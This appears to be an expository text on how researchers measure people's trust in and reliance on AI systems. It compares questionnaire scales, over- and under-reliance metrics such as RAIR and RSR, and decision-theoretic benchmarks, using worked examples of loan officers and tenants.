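A correlation uses more than two levels of reliability but has a similar limitation. It measures whether two series rise and fall together, so adding a constant to one of them doesn't change the correlation. Suppose a system is right 50, 60, 70 and 80% of the time in four periods, and a user's ratings on a 100-point scale are 70, 80, 90 and 100. The correlation is 1, but if the ratings mean expected accuracy, the user over-trusts the system by 20 points in every period.

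The correlation between the accuracy people expect and a system's actual accuracy stays the same if you add a constant to either one or multiply it by a positive constant. For systems that were right 60, 75 and 90 times in 100, Dana expected 74, 75 and 76, Ben expected 70, 85 and 100, and Chloe got all three right. All three people have a correlation of 1, even though Dana's expectations barely differed between systems and Ben's were always 10 points too high.

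The slope is more informative here because it shows how far ratings move for a given change in reliability. It is 0.07 for Dana and 1 for the other two. Merritt and colleagues base their measure of trust sensitivity on this kind of responsiveness, but they note that a very sensitive user may be overreacting. A researcher using a seven-point scale can see that Ben's rating moves more than Dana's, but not which of them moves by the right amount.

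### The same belief in different boxes

Suppose Dana and Ben both expect the lending system to be right 80 times in 100. Dana ticks 5 because she saves 7 for things that never fail. Ben ticks 6 because the bank's previous system was worse. Someone comparing their answers would conclude that Ben trusts the system more. The opposite mistake is possible too, when people with different beliefs tick the same box. (People also really do differ in how readily they trust, which makes these habits harder to detect.)

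The simplest precaution is to compare each person with themselves. If the AI's accuracy drops and Dana's trust rating goes from 5 to 3 while Ben's goes from 6 to 4, both have fallen by two points, and any difference in how they habitually use the scale cancels out. This works less well near the ends of the scale, since someone who starts at 7 can't go up. Of the 96 publications that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, 49 only compared different people with each other, 25 only compared people with themselves, and 22 did both.

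Another remedy is anchoring vignettes, which survey researchers use to compare people who interpret a scale differently. Everyone rates the same short descriptions as well as their own case. Dana and Ben might each rate a lending system that is right 70 times in 100 and another that is right 90 times. Dana gives these 4 and 6, and Ben gives them 5 and 7. Each rated their own system halfway between the two, Dana at 5 and Ben at 6, so those two ratings probably mean the same thing.

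Vignettes that state a system's accuracy would also let researchers compare the ratings with performance. If the bank's system is right only 55% of the time, both officers over-trust it, because they rated it above a system that is right 70% of the time. An ordinary trust score can't provide even this rough evidence of over-trust.

The method assumes that each person rates the vignettes by the same standard as their own system, and that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way. When the ratings are of trust, the correction can also remove real differences in how much people are willing to trust. Dana may give every system a lower score than Ben does because she would lose her job over a bad loan and he wouldn't. The correction would treat her lower scores as a habit of ticking low numbers and remove the difference.

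Researchers use tests of measurement invariance to check whether people with the same level of trust give the same answers in different groups. The tests treat the answer to each item as an intercept plus a loading multiplied by the person's trust. Suppose trust is the number of correct recommendations a person expects out of 100, and the loading for "the AI is dependable" is 0.05 in two countries. The intercept is 1 in the first country and 2 in the second. Someone who expects 80 then answers 5 in the first country and 6 in the second. Because the loadings are equal, a fall of 20 in trust lowers the answer by one point in both countries, so researchers can compare changes. To compare averages, they also need equal intercepts.

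Sun and colleagues point out that developers of trust scales do not consistently run such tests. Without one, a difference in average scores between two countries could come partly from differences in how people answer the questions rather than in how much they trust AI.

Passing the test would not rule this out. The test finds items that behave differently from the others, so if everyone in one country ticks one box higher on every item, the shift shows up as greater trust. The test also compares groups, so it would not help with Dana and Ben if they belonged to the same one. Even if everyone used the scale identically, researchers wouldn't know what accuracy a 5 stood for.

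### Asking for a percentage

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by asking Dana how many of the next 100 recommendations she expects to be right. If she answers 80 and 72 are right, she overestimated the system by 8 points. Steyvers and colleagues could calculate a calibration error for language models because they asked for probabilities. This kind of question also has a correct answer, so researchers can reward people for getting close to it. Ventura and colleagues paid a bonus to the 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy. To do the same for trust ratings, they would first have had to decide what the right rating was.

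The question has to specify which cases it covers and what counts as "right". A legal summary that omits a minor point may be acceptable to one lawyer and wrong to another. The answer also doesn't show how sure the person is of it. Dana might say 80 after seeing two recommendations or after seeing a thousand, and she should be much quicker to change her mind if she has seen only two.

More importantly, trust includes more than a belief about how accurate a system is. An applicant who risks being wrongly refused may be warier than Dana even if they both give the same estimate of accuracy. Dana's estimate also wouldn't show whether Dana is suspicious of the bank's reasons for building the system. And people can change their estimate without becoming more willing to take advice, as in the 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke that Mehrotra and colleagues describe.

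Emotional trust is even harder to express as a percentage. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) describes a scale with separate scores for cognitive and affective trust. High trust raised the affective score more when it had developed through an emotional route. Emotional trust may affect whether people keep using a chatbot, but testing the chatbot's accuracy can't show how much emotional trust would be right.

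Some evidence suggests that people don't distinguish much between trusting a prediction, thinking it accurate and finding it trustworthy. In Ventura and colleagues' study, participants' trust in a prediction correlated at 0.87 with their estimate of its accuracy and at 0.93 with how trustworthy they found it. However, they answered all three questions on the same kind of slider, one after another, about skin lesions that weren't their own. They might have distinguished more carefully if the system had been diagnosing them.

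For some purposes, people's beliefs about an AI's reliability may be more useful to measure than their trust. In Merritt and colleagues' experiment with X-ray images, accurate beliefs about the aid's reliability predicted performance, while the sensitivity of trust did not. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) similarly focuses on how accurately people assess trustworthiness rather than on trust calibration, on the grounds that researchers define and measure calibration in too many ways.

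### Subtracting one score from another

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a system that tries to measure calibration during a conversation. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. At each step, the system estimated the person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1, and subtracted trustworthiness from trust. If the gap was larger than a threshold, the system recorded over-trust or under-trust and displayed a warning. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

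Ding and colleagues justify the common scale by interpreting both numbers as the probability that the system is trustworthy. Both formulas start with the weight of evidence in favour of trust and add a share of the undecided weight. For example, the chatbot began with 0.85 in favour, nothing against and 0.15 undecided. Half of the undecided weight goes to each side, which gives 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.925.

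The formulas keep both numbers between 0 and 1, but their meaning depends on the data used to calculate them. The chatbot's starting score of 0.925 was the underlying model's result on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The person's starting score was the average of their questionnaire answers, rescaled from 1–7 to 0–1. The questions covered topics such as general willingness to trust AI, aversion to risk and concern about privacy. Ding and colleagues did not reverse the scoring for the last two, so participants who worried more about privacy got *higher* trust scores.

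Participants' average starting score was 0.658, so the average gap was −0.267, and CRiDiT classified all fifteen people as under-trusting before they had talked to the chatbot. Someone who answered 6 to every question would have scored 0.833 and also counted as under-trusting. Someone who answered 7 throughout would have scored 1, which counts as over-trust for legal and financial tasks but as calibrated trust for hiring. Raising every answer by one point adds 0.167 to the score, which is more than the full width of the range that counts as calibrated in any of the three settings. If the researchers had divided the answers by 7 instead, answering 6 throughout would have given a score of 0.857, which counts as calibrated for financial tasks and hiring.

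The scores did not become much more comparable once the conversation started. The chatbot's score changed when a human observer marked something as good or bad and rated its severity, so it was partly another person's opinion. The participant's score gave a weight of 0.845 to whether they accepted the answer and 0.155 to their ratings. An officer who accepted everything because she was short of time would have appeared to trust the chatbot.

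The chatbot's score and the participant's score also changed at different moments. In one legal session, the observer recorded a fault before the participant saw the faulty answer. The gap rose to +0.384, which CRiDiT recorded as over-trust. After the participant rated the answer, the gap fell to +0.158. Much of the apparent over-trust came from comparing the chatbot's new score with the participant's old one.

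Ding and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that nobody has independently established that the two scores are comparable. They also found that a fixed threshold did not make the system more sensitive where the stakes were higher. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold, but the gap exceeded it at only 64% of steps, compared with 82% for financial tasks and 69% for hiring, because gaps were smaller in the legal sessions.

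The proposed next version would start from evidence about the chatbot's performance on the task at hand, or leave the calibration state undefined until there is enough evidence. It would also record what produced each score, so that the system can identify which side a gap comes from. Both changes would help, but the human score needs a defined unit too. One option is to ask a lawyer how many of the chatbot's next ten citations will be correct, then check the citations. A gap of two citations would mean the same thing for every lawyer, and the threshold could depend on how serious a wrong citation would be.

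## What can people's behaviour show about calibration?

Researchers can record what people do with an AI system's advice instead of asking them to rate their trust. If they know the right answers, they can also count how often a person followed bad advice or ignored good advice. These counts measure reliance, which many researchers treat as demonstrated trust. But the same person can look too trusting or not trusting enough depending on which count researchers use, and people also follow advice for reasons other than trust.

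### One hundred loan decisions

Suppose the bank gives Dana 100 old applications for which it knows the right decision. For each one, she decides whether to approve or refuse it, sees the AI's recommendation, and then makes a final decision. Her first decisions are right 60 times, and the AI's recommendations are right 80 times.

| Dana's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | What Dana does | Right at the end |
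| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps all 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches 21 times, keeps 9 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps 4, switches 6 times | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps all 10 | 0 |

Her final accuracy is 75%.

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Dana's final decision matched it in 50 + 21 + 6 + 10 = 87 of 100 cases, so her agreement rate is 87%. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Dana initially disagreed with the AI 40 times and switched 27 times, so her switch rate is 67.5%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that neither rate accounts for whether the advice was right.

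People's behaviour can show over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts. Dana accepts 16 of 20, or 80%. Under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that a person rejects. Dana rejects 9 of 80, or 11.25%. Both rates fit a common definition of appropriate reliance, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong.

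*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that use only the cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

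RAIR = 21 / (21 + 9) = 0.70

RSR = 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40

(Dana's RSR depends on only ten cases, so a single decision moves it by 0.10.)

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the other 60 cases because the AI gave the same answer Dana had already chosen. If she keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

### Why the verdicts differ

The AI helped Dana, whose accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, although she would have got 80% by copying it. Her over-reliance of 80% makes her look far too trusting, and her under-reliance of 11.25% makes it seem that she rarely turns down good advice.

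Both of these rates depend heavily on cases where the AI agreed with her. Her first answer already matched 10 of the 16 wrong recommendations she accepted, so the AI changed a right answer to a wrong one only 6 times. It also matched 50 of the 80 right recommendations, and she rejected 9 of the other 30. Schemmer and colleagues think it makes a major ethical difference whether the AI convinced someone to accept a wrong answer or she couldn't have solved the case alone anyway.

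Leaving out the confirmed cases also means that RAIR and RSR can't detect when an AI's agreement keeps people from catching their own errors. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. Dana might have caught some of the ten errors she shared with the AI if it had not agreed with her.

Researchers also define over-reliance in more than one way. The formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divide by the 40 initial disagreements and count over-reliance only when a person gives up a right answer. By these formulas, Dana's over-reliance is 6/40, or 15%, and her under-reliance is 9/40, or 22.5%. She now seems to ignore good advice more than she accepts bad advice, the reverse of the earlier result. Anyone comparing rates from two studies needs to check how each study calculated them.

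The agreement rate also doesn't determine how good the decisions are. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate final accuracy by adding the right recommendations a person accepts to the wrong ones she overrides. For Dana this is 71 + 4 = 75. With the same 87 acceptances, she could have reached 93% by accepting all 80 right recommendations and overriding 13 wrong ones, or fallen to 67% by accepting all 20 wrong recommendations and overriding 13 right ones. Accepting 87 recommendations at random would have given her about 72% on average, so she chose which ones to accept only slightly better than chance.

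There are also very different ways to improve. Dana could accept everything, or she could stop giving up so many of her right answers.

| Measure | Dana now | Accepts everything | Keeps 9 of her 10 contradicted right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement rate | 87% | 100% | 82% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 100% | 55% |
| Under-reliance | 11.25% | 0% | 11.25% |
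| RAIR | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that two interventions can look equally effective when judged by accuracy, even if one makes people override the AI more often and the other less often. The difference matters if the bank later installs a worse system, because an officer who accepts every recommendation will make every mistake the new system makes.

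### Willingness to switch and discrimination

Dana switched in 70% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 60% when it was wrong. The 10-point difference is a rough measure of her discrimination, because someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would switch equally often in both cases. That person's RAIR and RSR would add up to about 1. Dana's add up to 1.10, while perfect discrimination would give 2.

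If a person simply becomes more willing to switch, her RAIR rises and her RSR falls. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this kind of trade-off. People who saw explanations containing examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations based only on features of the case, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. A researcher who reported only RAIR would have missed the lower RSR and recommended the examples. The estimates were imprecise. The increase in RAIR could have been from 0.3% to 32.9%, and the decrease in RSR from 1.0% to 24.6%.

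According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), cognitive forcing functions, which push people to think before they accept an AI's answer, reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

A combined score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that drew on several kinds of data. Participants saw the advice either as a single recommendation or broken down by kind of data. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the single recommendation and by 3.8 points for the broken-down advice. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

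An increase like this can happen without any discrimination if the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an explanation makes people accept an extra 5% of its right recommendations and an extra 5% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 decisions, they accept four more right recommendations and one more wrong one. Their appropriate reliance rises by three percentage points, although they are no better at spotting errors.

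### Measuring the AI's influence

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, measured how much a technology influences people's decisions, which they call dominance. Raees and Papangelis explain that this approach sorts every combination of a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer by whether the result is beneficial or detrimental. The AI changed 27 of Dana's answers, 21 for the better and 6 for the worse. This net gain of 15 correct answers accounts for the rise in her accuracy from 60% to 75%.

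The dominance view also includes the cases that RAIR and RSR leave out. The 50 cases where Dana and the AI were both right count as beneficial reliance, and the 10 where both were wrong count as detrimental reliance. The labels can be confusing, because Dana's 21 good switches count as "beneficial over-reliance" when most people would just call them good decisions.

Cabitza and colleagues applied their methods to four medical case studies, where influence is easy to miss. For example, a radiologist who agrees with an AI on 87 of 100 scans might have changed her mind on 27 of them or on none. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues later found, in *Under what influence* (2026), differences between kinds of scan that agreement scores had not shown. The AI influenced decisions about X-rays most. For MRI scans, people stuck to their first answers so strongly that it undermined the AI's potential benefit.

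### What researchers have measured

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used the traditional view and measured only whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used the dominance view. Thirteen studies measured whether people accept too much advice (over-reliance), but only eight measured whether they accept too little (under-reliance).

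In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd-workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Lay participants cause a problem for RSR. Suppose a novice knows the answer to 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. She gets about 60 right, as Dana did, but 40 of her right answers are lucky guesses. If an AI that is right 80% of the time contradicts one of her guesses, it is sensible for her to switch, given what she knows. But if she switches and the AI is wrong, her RSR falls.

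Schemmer and colleagues note that people should always follow an AI that is more accurate than they are if its errors are random and nobody can detect them. Someone who does this has an RSR of zero. The researchers designed their measures for tasks where many errors follow a pattern that people might recognise. What counts as a good RSR therefore depends on whether the person could have spotted the AI's errors, and a low score is a reason to check this.

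### What asking for a first answer changes

Participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice in 20 of the 22 studies. Researchers need this answer to calculate RAIR and RSR, but asking for it can change how people use the advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, staying too close to it. Dana may find it harder to abandon a refusal she has just entered than one she was only considering. Anchoring would lower her RAIR and raise her RSR. Answering first also makes her study the file, which she might not do if the recommendation were already on the screen. An experiment that asks for a first answer may therefore underestimate how much bad advice people accept at work, where many systems show the recommendation immediately.

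Researchers can estimate RAIR and RSR for a group without asking anyone to answer twice. They randomly assign officers to work either without the AI or with its advice from the start. Suppose the officers without advice are right on 50 of the 80 cases where the AI is right, and on 10 of the 20 where it is wrong. The officers with advice are right on 71 of the 80 and 4 of the 20. If officers never reject advice that matches the answer they would have reached on their own, the AI corrected 21 of 30 errors and turned 6 of 10 right answers wrong. This gives a RAIR of 0.70 and an RSR of 0.40, the same as Dana's. But it doesn't show which officers the AI helped or misled, because no officer answers the same case both with and without advice.

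### Deviation from ideal behaviour

Another method is to work out the best possible behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers with a behavioural measure of this kind. In one of them, Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images. Participants could check images themselves or hand them to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could use the aid's reliability to work out how many images a participant ought to hand over. Handing over more than that, say 18, might then count as over-trust, and handing over fewer, say 10, as under-trust.

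An invented example shows where the ideal number comes from. A participant has 20 images to classify in a short time and earns a point for each correct one. The more images she checks herself, the more she has to rush. She gets 95% of those right if she checks two, 85% if she checks six and 75% if she checks ten.

| Images handed over | Images she checks | Expected points, aid right 70% of the time | Expected points, aid right 90% of the time |
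| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 at 75% | 7.5 + 7.0 = 14.5 | 7.5 + 9.0 = 16.5 |
| 14 | 6 at 85% | 5.1 + 9.8 = 14.9 | 5.1 + 12.6 = 17.7 |
| 18 | 2 at 95% | 1.9 + 12.6 = 14.5 | 1.9 + 16.2 = 18.1 |

She should hand over 14 images to the less reliable aid and 18 to the more reliable one. Participants in Jensen and colleagues' study tended to delegate too much to a low-reliability aid and too little to a high-reliability one, as people would if their trust responded too weakly to reliability.

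This method has an advantage over questionnaires, because the ideal and the person's choice are both numbers of images. Its weakness is that the ideal depends on everything the researcher puts into the calculation. A participant who can check images faster without losing accuracy should hand over fewer of them, so a single ideal for everybody may misclassify her. Missing the ideal can also make little difference to the score. With the 70% aid, handing over 18 images instead of 14 loses only 0.4 points, which many participants would happily give up for an easier round. Wischnewski and colleagues similarly point out that people may delegate more because they want less work, and that the researcher will record this as trust.

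### Behaviour with language models

Reliance is harder to count with language models because their answers contain several claims. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports an experiment in which 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Four of the model's answers were right and four were wrong. Participants saw either no information about uncertainty or the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step in its reasoning, or individual words.

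Showing uncertainty word by word made participants agree with the model more. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made participants less confident in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. More agreement was not in itself an improvement, because half the model's answers were wrong and someone who agreed with all of them would score 50%.

The researchers also recorded whether participants searched the web or opened the links provided. People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step did this less often, although they agreed with the model no more than people who saw no uncertainty. The agreement rate alone would not have shown this effect, because it counts someone who accepts an answer after looking it up the same as someone who accepts it immediately, even though the first person relies on the model much less.

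Checking is also harder to judge than acceptance. Participants might reasonably have looked up less information if the uncertainty display directed them to the doubtful steps, but if it only reassured them, they were relying on the display instead of evidence. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know whether participants skipped checks on the wrong answers.

Raees and Papangelis add that most existing metrics assume there is a fixed right answer and that people either accept or reject the AI's output. A lawyer who keeps three paragraphs of a model's draft, rewrites one and deletes another has accepted only part of the draft. Researchers could score each paragraph separately, but they would then have to decide whether an invented citation counts for more than a clumsy sentence.

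### Reliance without trust

Factors other than time pressure can also make people's reliance differ from their trust. Schoeffer and colleagues describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because other factors, such as perceived risk, also affect what people do. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

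Effort and rules can have the same effect. If the bank makes officers write a one-page justification whenever they overrule the AI, Dana may accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid the paperwork. If it forbids them to overrule the AI, her agreement rate will be 100% whatever she thinks of the system. If it punishes officers only for bad loans they approved, they might reject loans even when they trust the AI's recommendation to approve them.

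Behaviour can also mislead because a person either switches to the AI's answer or doesn't, while trust has degrees. The AI was right in 30 of Dana's 40 disagreements with it, or 75%. If she had known this but couldn't tell which 30, she should have switched every time and got 30 right instead of 25. Her switch rate would then have been 100%, even though her belief was perfectly calibrated at 75%. It would also have been 100% if she had believed the figure was 55% or 99%. So a researcher who treats the switch rate as her level of trust, and compares it with the AI's accuracy, will find over-trust where there may be none.

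Changing the stakes can narrow the range of beliefs that would explain a person's choices. Suppose an officer accepts the AI's advice when wrongly accepting it would do as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, but rejects it when wrongly accepting it would do three times as much harm. If she cares only about these harms, she must think the AI has between a 50% and a 75% chance of being right.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' reported reliance on the AI with their actual reliance. Their questionnaire scores for reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, and explained about 18% of the variation in this behaviour. The scores correlated at only 0.26 with how often participants used the AI's explanations. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported less reliance on the AI.

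Part of this gap may be measurement error. If random error made up 20% of the variation in the questionnaire scores and 40% of the variation in behaviour, the correlation would be at most about 0.69 (√(0.8 × 0.6)), even if the attitude completely determined the behaviour. A correlation of 0.425 is well below that limit, so under these assumptions much of the variation in behaviour could have other causes. Researchers who have only one of the two measures shouldn't use it as a substitute for the other.

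### Does trust matter if reliance determines the outcome?

If the bank only wants to know how well its officers and the AI decide together under present conditions, reliance is what matters, and a trust questionnaire would add little. A bad loan loses the same amount of money whether Dana approved it because she trusted the AI or because she was in a hurry.

But the bank also needs to know why people rely on the AI if it wants to change what they do. Suppose Dana and Ben both accept 16 of 20 wrong recommendations. Dana knows how often the AI is wrong but has no time to check. Ben has time but thinks the AI is almost never wrong. Showing them the AI's real accuracy could help Ben but would tell Dana nothing new. Giving them more time per file could help Dana, but Ben might just finish early. Because Dana and Ben have the same reliance figures, the bank can't use those figures to choose between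 the remedies.

Varying the conditions could show more. If Dana accepts less wrong advice when she has twice as long to decide, time pressure probably contributed. If Ben accepts less after he sees the accuracy figures, his beliefs about the AI's accuracy probably contributed. These tests take more work than recording ordinary decisions, so an easier first step would be to ask both officers how many of the next 100 recommendations they expect to be right.

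Reliance also differs from the outcome. Dana could reach 80% accuracy with very different patterns of reliance, and accuracy leaves out some of what users want. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of AI for clinicians miss other kinds of value when they measure only trust, reliance, acceptance or performance on the task the AI was trained for. For example, an AI that always agrees with a doctor's first diagnosis can never change her answer, so its RAIR and RSR are undefined, but it might still save her an hour a day by drafting her notes.

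## Why does the right level of trust differ from person to person?

People who call trust in AI "subjective" may be making any of three claims. One is that reports of trust are private, so only Dana knows what she means by a 5 out of 7. Another is that dispositions vary, so some people trust a new system more readily than others, however it behaves. The third is that the right level of trust varies, so Dana should rely on a system more than Chloe should, even if both know everything about it.

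Private reports and varying dispositions make it hard to measure how much people trust a system, but they don't settle whether everyone should trust it equally. If the right level varies, a researcher who applies one standard to everyone will mistake some people's appropriate trust for over-trust or under-trust.

The right level of reliance on an AI system differs from person to person because it depends on facts about the user, such as how skilled she is, what she stands to lose and how easily she can check the system's output. It can still be objective, as the right dose of a drug is. The dose depends on the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, and a doctor who knows these facts can work it out, but can also get it wrong.

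### Different skills

Suppose the lending system is right on 80 of every 100 applications. Working alone, Dana is right on 60 and Chloe on 90. Every wrong decision costs the same, and neither officer has any way to tell which recommendations are wrong.

| | Dana | Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right when working alone | 60 | 90 |
| Disagreements with the system | 44 | 26 |
| Disagreements in which the system is right | 32 | 8 |
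| Right if she always follows the system | 80 | 80 |

Dana should always follow the system, because this raises her score from 60 to 80. Chloe should never follow it, because her score would fall from 90 to 80. Yet both should believe that it is right 80% of the time. (The numbers of disagreements assume that the officers' errors are independent of the system's. A different overlap would change them, but the gain or loss from always following the system would still be the difference between the two accuracies.)

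Both officers fall short on the usual measures of reliance, even though neither could have done better with what she knew. Dana accepts all 20 wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance is 100%. Chloe rejects 8 of the 80 right ones, so her under-reliance is 10%. This happens because these measures, like others that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, score a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* calls this outcome-graded reliance. It proposes strategy-graded reliance instead, which depends on the accuracy one could have expected from the person and from the AI beforehand.

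The right level of trust changes if Chloe can tell which applications the system judges better than she does. If she gets only 70% of applications with foreign income right, and the system gets 90% of them right, she should follow it on those and ignore it on the rest. The size of the difference in accuracy matters too. An officer who is right 79% of the time would gain only one correct decision in a hundred by following the system, so it would be harsh to call her miscalibrated for preferring her own judgement.

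### Different stakes

Now suppose two tenants ask the same legal chatbot how much notice they must give. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check that always finds the error. Without a check, the average loss per answer is (1 − p)L. With one, the cost is c. Checking therefore pays when

(1 − p)L > c.

The chatbot is right 95% of the time, and a check costs each tenant 1.

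| | Loss from an error | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a check | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant who could lose a small fee | 10 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 1 | Accept |
| Tenant who could lose her flat | 100 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 1 | Check |

The break-even loss is 20. Both tenants use the same chatbot and have the same correct belief about it, but one should accept its answers and the other should check every one.

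The cost of a check also depends on the person. A lawyer who can look up the rule at a cost of 0.3 should check even when only 10 is at stake, because the check saves 0.5 on average. Real checks also miss some errors. If a check finds an error with probability d, it is worth making when (1 − p)dL > c. Suppose the tenant who could lose her flat knows so little law that she would notice only one error in ten. Checking the answer herself would save 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average but cost 1, so she shouldn't do it, despite the high stakes. She should pay someone who knows the law, or use something other than the chatbot.

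If both tenants think the chatbot is right 99.5% of the time, neither will check. This mistake costs the tenant with 10 at stake nothing, but the tenant with 100 at stake loses an average of 5 per answer when she could have paid 1 to check.

This rule describes what people should do, which may differ from what they do. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer to wrong advice more often. The difference was a trend with a medium effect size, and thinking for longer is a much weaker check than looking up the answer. Still, researchers can't assume that people with more to lose will rely on AI less.

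### What people should agree on

The two officers should agree that the lending system is right 80% of the time, and the two tenants should agree on 95% for the chatbot. Anyone who believes something very different is wrong about a fact that is the same for everyone. Feedback can correct this kind of mistake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback adjusted to how helpful a language model's advice was, both in open-ended conversations and with fixed hints. They didn't adjust in the same way to advice from other people.

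Even this shared belief can reasonably differ between people. If Dana handles only self-employed applicants and Chloe only salaried ones, each should go by the system's accuracy on her own files. Two people estimating the same accuracy may also reasonably disagree for now if they have seen different samples of the system's work.

The right level of reliance differs from person to person because it depends on skill, stakes and the effort of checking, as well as on the system's accuracy. Whether the right level of trust also differs depends on how trust is defined. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate trust, but writers often link it to how well the system performs. If trust means the accuracy a person expects, everyone who uses the system for the same cases has the same target, but if it includes willingness to depend on the system, the target varies between people.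 It is unclear which of these a questionnaire item such as "I can trust the system" measures, so Chloe might reasonably give a low answer about a system whose accuracy she knows exactly.

### A benchmark based on decisions

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) develops a way to calculate how much people should rely on an AI, in order to resolve a contradiction. When a person and an AI together do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little. But under the usual definition, most of the loss in such cases often comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on the AI too much.

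To use the framework, a researcher first describes the decision by listing the possible states of the world (the applicant will repay or won't), the actions, the signals available to the person, how the signals relate to the states, and the payoff for each action in each state. The signals are the file, the AI's recommendation and the answer the person would have given alone. The final decision is then a choice between the person's own recommendation and the AI's. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the two differ.

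In Dana's test on 100 old applications, she and the AI were both right on 50 and disagreed on 40. She switched to the AI's answer 27 times. Suppose 27 of the disagreements were about salaried applicants and the AI was right in 25 of them, while the other 13 were about self-employed applicants and the AI was right in only 5.

The *rational baseline* is the score from always using whichever recommender is better overall. Always following the AI scores 80 and always following Dana scores 60, so the baseline is 80. The *rational benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each recommender is right for each kind of file. She follows the AI on salaried applicants and Dana on self-employed ones, and scores 50 + 25 + 8 = 83. She follows the AI in 27 of 40 disagreements, or 67.5%, which is the appropriate level of reliance.

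Dana also followed the AI in 27 of 40 disagreements, but she got only 75 right. To explain such shortfalls, Guo and colleagues also calculate the best score an ideal decision-maker could get while switching as often as the person did. The table compares Dana with Ben, who gives the same first answers but switches every time.

| | Dana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational baseline | 80 | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | 83 | 83 |
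| Share of disagreements in which the person switches | 67.5% | 100% |
| Best possible score with that many switches | 83 | 80 |
| Actual score | 75 | 80 |

The loss from relying too much or too little is the benchmark minus the best possible score with that many switches. The loss from poor discrimination is that best possible score minus the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the benchmark minus the baseline, here 3, which is the most that combining the two recommenders could add.

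Dana's reliance loss is (83 − 83)/3 = 0 and her discrimination loss is (83 − 75)/3 = 2.67. Ben's reliance loss is (83 − 80)/3 = 1 and his discrimination loss is 0. Dana switched the right number of times but on the wrong files, while Ben switched too often and still made five more correct decisions than she did. Telling Dana the AI's overall accuracy would help her little unless she also learned where it goes wrong.

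The right level of reliance depends on how bad each kind of error is, so it can change even if nobody's accuracy does. Suppose that in the 13 disagreements about self-employed applicants, the AI recommended approval and Dana refusal. Following the AI produces 8 bad loans, and following Dana produces 5 wrongful refusals. A bank that considers both errors equally bad should follow Dana. A charity that considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a bad loan should follow the AI, because 5 wrongful refusals are as bad as 15 bad loans. The charity should follow the AI on salaried applicants too, so its appropriate level of reliance is 100%.

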